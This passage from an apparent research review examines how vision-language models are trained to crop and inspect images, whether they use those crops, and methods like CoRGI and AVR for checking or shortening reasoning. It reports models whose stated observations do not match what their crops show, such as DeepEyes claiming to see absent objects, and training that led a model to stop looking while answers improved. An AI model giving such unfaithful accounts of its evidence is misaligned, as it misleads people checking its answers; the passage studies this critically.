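$$R_k = \begin{cases} b + \eta\, n_k & \text{if } u_k > h_0 \\ -b & \text{if } u_k < h_0 \end{cases}$$

The method gives each look with an overlap above the threshold $h_0$ a fixed reward $b$, plus a bonus $\eta$ for each of the $n_k$ full steps of overlap above the threshold. A look below the threshold gets a reward of $-b$. The method averages these rewards and subtracts a penalty for too many looks. It also increases the reward for good looks when the answer is right and the penalty for bad looks when it is wrong.

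This part of the reward gives zero to a model that never looks and less than zero to one that looks in the wrong place. This may be why a strict threshold of 0.5 led the model to stop looking. A threshold of 0.2 rewarded imprecise looks. The final version starts with a lenient threshold and then makes it stricter.

The main test was V*, which asks about small details in large photographs.

| Training | Right answers | Reference region covered | Looks per question |
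|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 28.2% | 2.65 |
| Rewards for answers but not for looks | 87.6% | stopped looking | stopped looking |
| Full rewards, unfiltered questions | 79.9% | 47.3% | 1.39 |
| Full rewards, filtered questions | 90.4% | 87.3% | 1.04 |

Of the 19 points gained, 16.2 came from training that ended with the model not looking at all. Rewarding the looks added only 2.8 points, or about five more right answers on the 191 questions in V*. The choice of training questions made a larger difference than the reward for looking.

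The reward did change which parts of the image the model cropped, which matters to anyone checking an answer. However, the coverage measure is generous because it counts only the share of the reference region that falls inside the crop, so a crop of the whole photograph would score 100%. The training reward discourages such crops by also taking crop size into account.

The result most relevant to stored knowledge comes from VLind, a benchmark that measures how far models rely on language priors. The trained model scored 76.1%, and the original scored 67.4%. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that active looking reduces reliance on priors, but they do not give a VLind score for the version that learned only from answers. That version achieved most of the gain on V* without looking, and the same could be true on VLind. The researchers also acknowledge that the dataset is small and that they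 have so far used the method to supervise only short chains of reasoning.

### Whether the model uses what it looked at

A model may not use a crop even when it shows the right region. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six models by replacing every crop a model requested with a random crop from the same picture. The model from Visual Rationale Learning was not among the six.

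DeepEyes, a model trained with rewards for correct answers, scored 83.3% on V* with its own crops, 83.8% with random crops and 83.3% without cropping, so the crops made almost no difference to its accuracy. With random crops, Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6%, compared with 82.3% without cropping. Its reasoning often identified the returned region as wrong, and it kept requesting crops until it reached the limit on 84.8% of the questions. Missing answers therefore account for part of the drop, but accuracy stayed well below normal when Wang, Peng and colleagues forced a final answer.

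Rewarding crops of the right region does not necessarily solve this problem. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined CodeV, whose training also rewarded such crops, by replacing the model's first crop with one centred on the object in question. In 87.9% of these cases, CodeV wrote that the object was not there. DeepEyes, by contrast, wrote that it could see the object in 98.8% of cases where the crop did not contain it.

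Zhao and colleagues also repeated the training of DeepEyes. As training progressed, its accuracy without cropping rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, but its claims about the crops became less and less related to what the crops showed. They suspect that the training questions caused the mismatch, because a model that can already answer them from the whole picture can ignore the crop and still be correct.

To address this, they periodically compare the current model's accuracy during training with the whole picture alone and with the correct crop added, and select only questions where the crop raises accuracy by a set amount. The resulting model correctly recognised whether the object was in the crop 94.5% of the time. Its accuracy on V* was 90.1%, up from 78.5% for the original model.

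This is better evidence of observation than a count of right answers. But the model was also trained on pictures with the important region hidden, for which the right response was that the question had no answer. This practice may have improved the recognition score. The model still claimed to see the object in 18.2% of its own crops that did not contain it.

Stronger models seem to use the image crops they request, at least on hard searches. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored much lower with random crops than with the crops they had requested, though still higher than with no crops.

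A crop helps most when it restores detail lost in shrinking the picture to fit the model. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) reports that only the smallest group of helpful zooms works by repeating visual tokens the model already had. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) reports that when a model receives the picture at full resolution, training can often give it the benefit of crops without using any at answer time. That would save time but remove the record of where the model looked.

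### Checking the rationale before the final answer

Yi and Shang (2026), in *CoRGI*, leave the model's way of reasoning alone and add a check between the rationale and the answer.

1. A vision-language model writes its reasoning as a series of statements.
2. A small classifier decides which statements need visual evidence and scores their importance.
3. For each of these, an object detector finds the relevant region, and a vision-language model describes what it shows.
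4. The original model receives the question, its reasoning and the new descriptions, and gives a final answer.

The correction procedure that Uppaal and colleagues tested rewrites false sentences, but CoRGI leaves them unchanged. Its abstract refers to filtering or correcting unsupported claims, but Yi and Shang acknowledge in their conclusion that it never revises the reasoning. If the model has written about stripes on the fossil, that sentence stays in the text next to a description that may contradict it, and the final model has to choose which to use.

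The main comparison is between CoRGI and direct answering, and it mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of checking. The comparison with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting is more useful.

| Model | Benchmark | Direct answer | Chain of thought | CoRGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ScienceQA | 81.2% | 82.7% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | ScienceQA | 58.2% | 63.4% | 63.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | ScienceQA | 75.1% | 74.6% | 77.5% |
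| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HallusionBench | 60.3% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | HallusionBench | 44.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | HallusionBench | 58.0% | 58.4% | 59.3% |

On ScienceQA, checking barely raised accuracy for two of the three models. It helped Qwen most on HallusionBench, where reasoning had lowered accuracy by 3.1 points and checking more than made up the loss. One would expect this if the new descriptions corrected some false statements.

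Other explanations remain possible, because the model also gets a second attempt at the question with more text to work from. Yi and Shang also tested Qwen with descriptions of the whole picture instead of the selected region. Accuracy fell by 0.1 points on ScienceQA, 0.3 on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, and 1.3 on VCR, a benchmark about everyday scenes. Finding the right region can't have mattered much on the first two. They did not test adding text of the same length with no useful evidence in it.

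The checker may also repeat the mistake it is supposed to find, because it can be the same kind of model as the one that wrote the reasoning, and its prompt includes the statement under test. As the folded newspaper example in PVFH-Bench showed, a question can lead a model to accept an object that isn't there, and a statement about stripes could do the same. This fault was obvious in an earlier version of CoRGI, for which Yi and Shang trained a separate model on 200,000 examples to write the evidence. The model often repeated the statement or described plausible scenes that the picture did not show.

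The extra work is considerable, since a rationale with five visual statements and one region for each would need the detector, five descriptions and another call for the final answer. Yi and Shang mention delay as a drawback but do not report how long the process takes. They also do not score whether the statements in these results are true. The classifier skips general remarks, so the sentence about how pythons kill their prey would remain, as would the useful one about the backbone.

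### Leaving out the reasoning

The most direct way to remove irrelevant background knowledge is to write less. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) presents AVR, a method that trains a model to choose among three formats. The model can answer directly, describe the relevant parts of the picture and then answer, or write a description, reasoning and an answer.

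They first tested how often Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, needed its reasoning. For each of 1,000 sampled questions, they told the model to write down what was relevant in the picture without reasoning, then to answer from that description without the picture. It answered 36.7% of the questions correctly without a reasoning stage. In a separate test, it answered 32.1% directly.

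The first figure measures more than unnecessary reasoning. The model knew the question when it wrote the description, so the description may have included the answer, as in the DISSECT experiment. The test would also count questions that the model could answer from stored knowledge without a description.

The model first learns the three formats from about 11,000 examples, then learns when to use each one through reinforcement learning on 44,000 questions. A right answer earns 1 point plus a bonus of 0.5 for answering directly, 0.3 for description only, or nothing for the full format. A wrong answer loses the bonus amount. The method also scales down the reward for responses over 300 tokens and, early in training, favours formats that the model has used less.

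These numbers encode a trade between accuracy and length. Suppose the model would be right with probability $p_d$ if it answered directly and $p_f$ if it reasoned in full. Ignoring the adjustments for length and variety, the expected rewards are

$$1.5\,p_d - 0.5\,(1 - p_d) = 2p_d - 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad p_f$$

If full reasoning is right 90% of the time, answering directly earns a higher reward whenever it is right more than 70% of the time, so the reward can favour a short answer that is noticeably less reliable.

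The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter models. AVR was trained from the Instruct version, so the Instruct column is the fairer baseline for measuring what that training added.

| Benchmark | Thinking | Instruct | AVR | Average tokens (Thinking, Instruct, AVR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench (reading text) | 81.3% | 84.8% | 85.6% | 477, 45, 59 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 77.5% | 76.3% | 80.3% | 501, 52, 64 |
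| MMMU | 58.3% | 49.1% | 59.8% | 1,332, 833, 129 |
| MathVista | 45.8% | 37.9% | 43.1% | 1,724, 878, 489 |

On OCRBench, AVR scored 4.3 points higher than the Thinking model with about an eighth of the text. The Instruct model also beat the Thinking model, by 3.5 points, so most of AVR's advantage came from not reasoning at length about questions that mostly require reading. On TextVQA, AVR scored 4 points higher than Instruct, plausibly because of its extra training, which included similar questions among its 44,000. On MathVista, AVR scored 2.7 points lower than the Thinking model, which suggests that some of the omitted reasoning was useful.

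Huang and colleagues also report that on OCRBench, AVR was right 90.3% of the time when it gave only a description and 75.2% when it used the full format. They suggest that unnecessary reasoning introduced errors. But the model chose which format to use, and it may have used the full one mainly for harder questions.

In one of the paper's examples, a question asks for the colour of the bags to the right of a man. The Thinking model confused the bags with red jackets and repeatedly revised its conclusion before answering red. AVR's shorter response, just "Black", was correct but gave readers no explanation to check.

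The other picture shows a cat on a laptop, and the question asks which clothes-making material these animals traditionally play with. Both models correctly answered yarn. The Thinking model added that people knit yarn into sweaters, scarves, hats and socks. AVR identified the cat, stated that cats often appear with balls of yarn, and answered, using only the stored knowledge that the question required.

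When Huang and colleagues inspected 1,000 outputs, only 4.3% mixed the stages, for example by explaining the purpose of a stop sign in the part reserved for description. They did not check whether the descriptions were true. A description of the fossil could still include invented stripes, and the model would then answer without a later step to catch the mistake. If the description were accurate, the shorter format would remove the remark about how pythons kill their prey, but also the useful sentence about the backbone.
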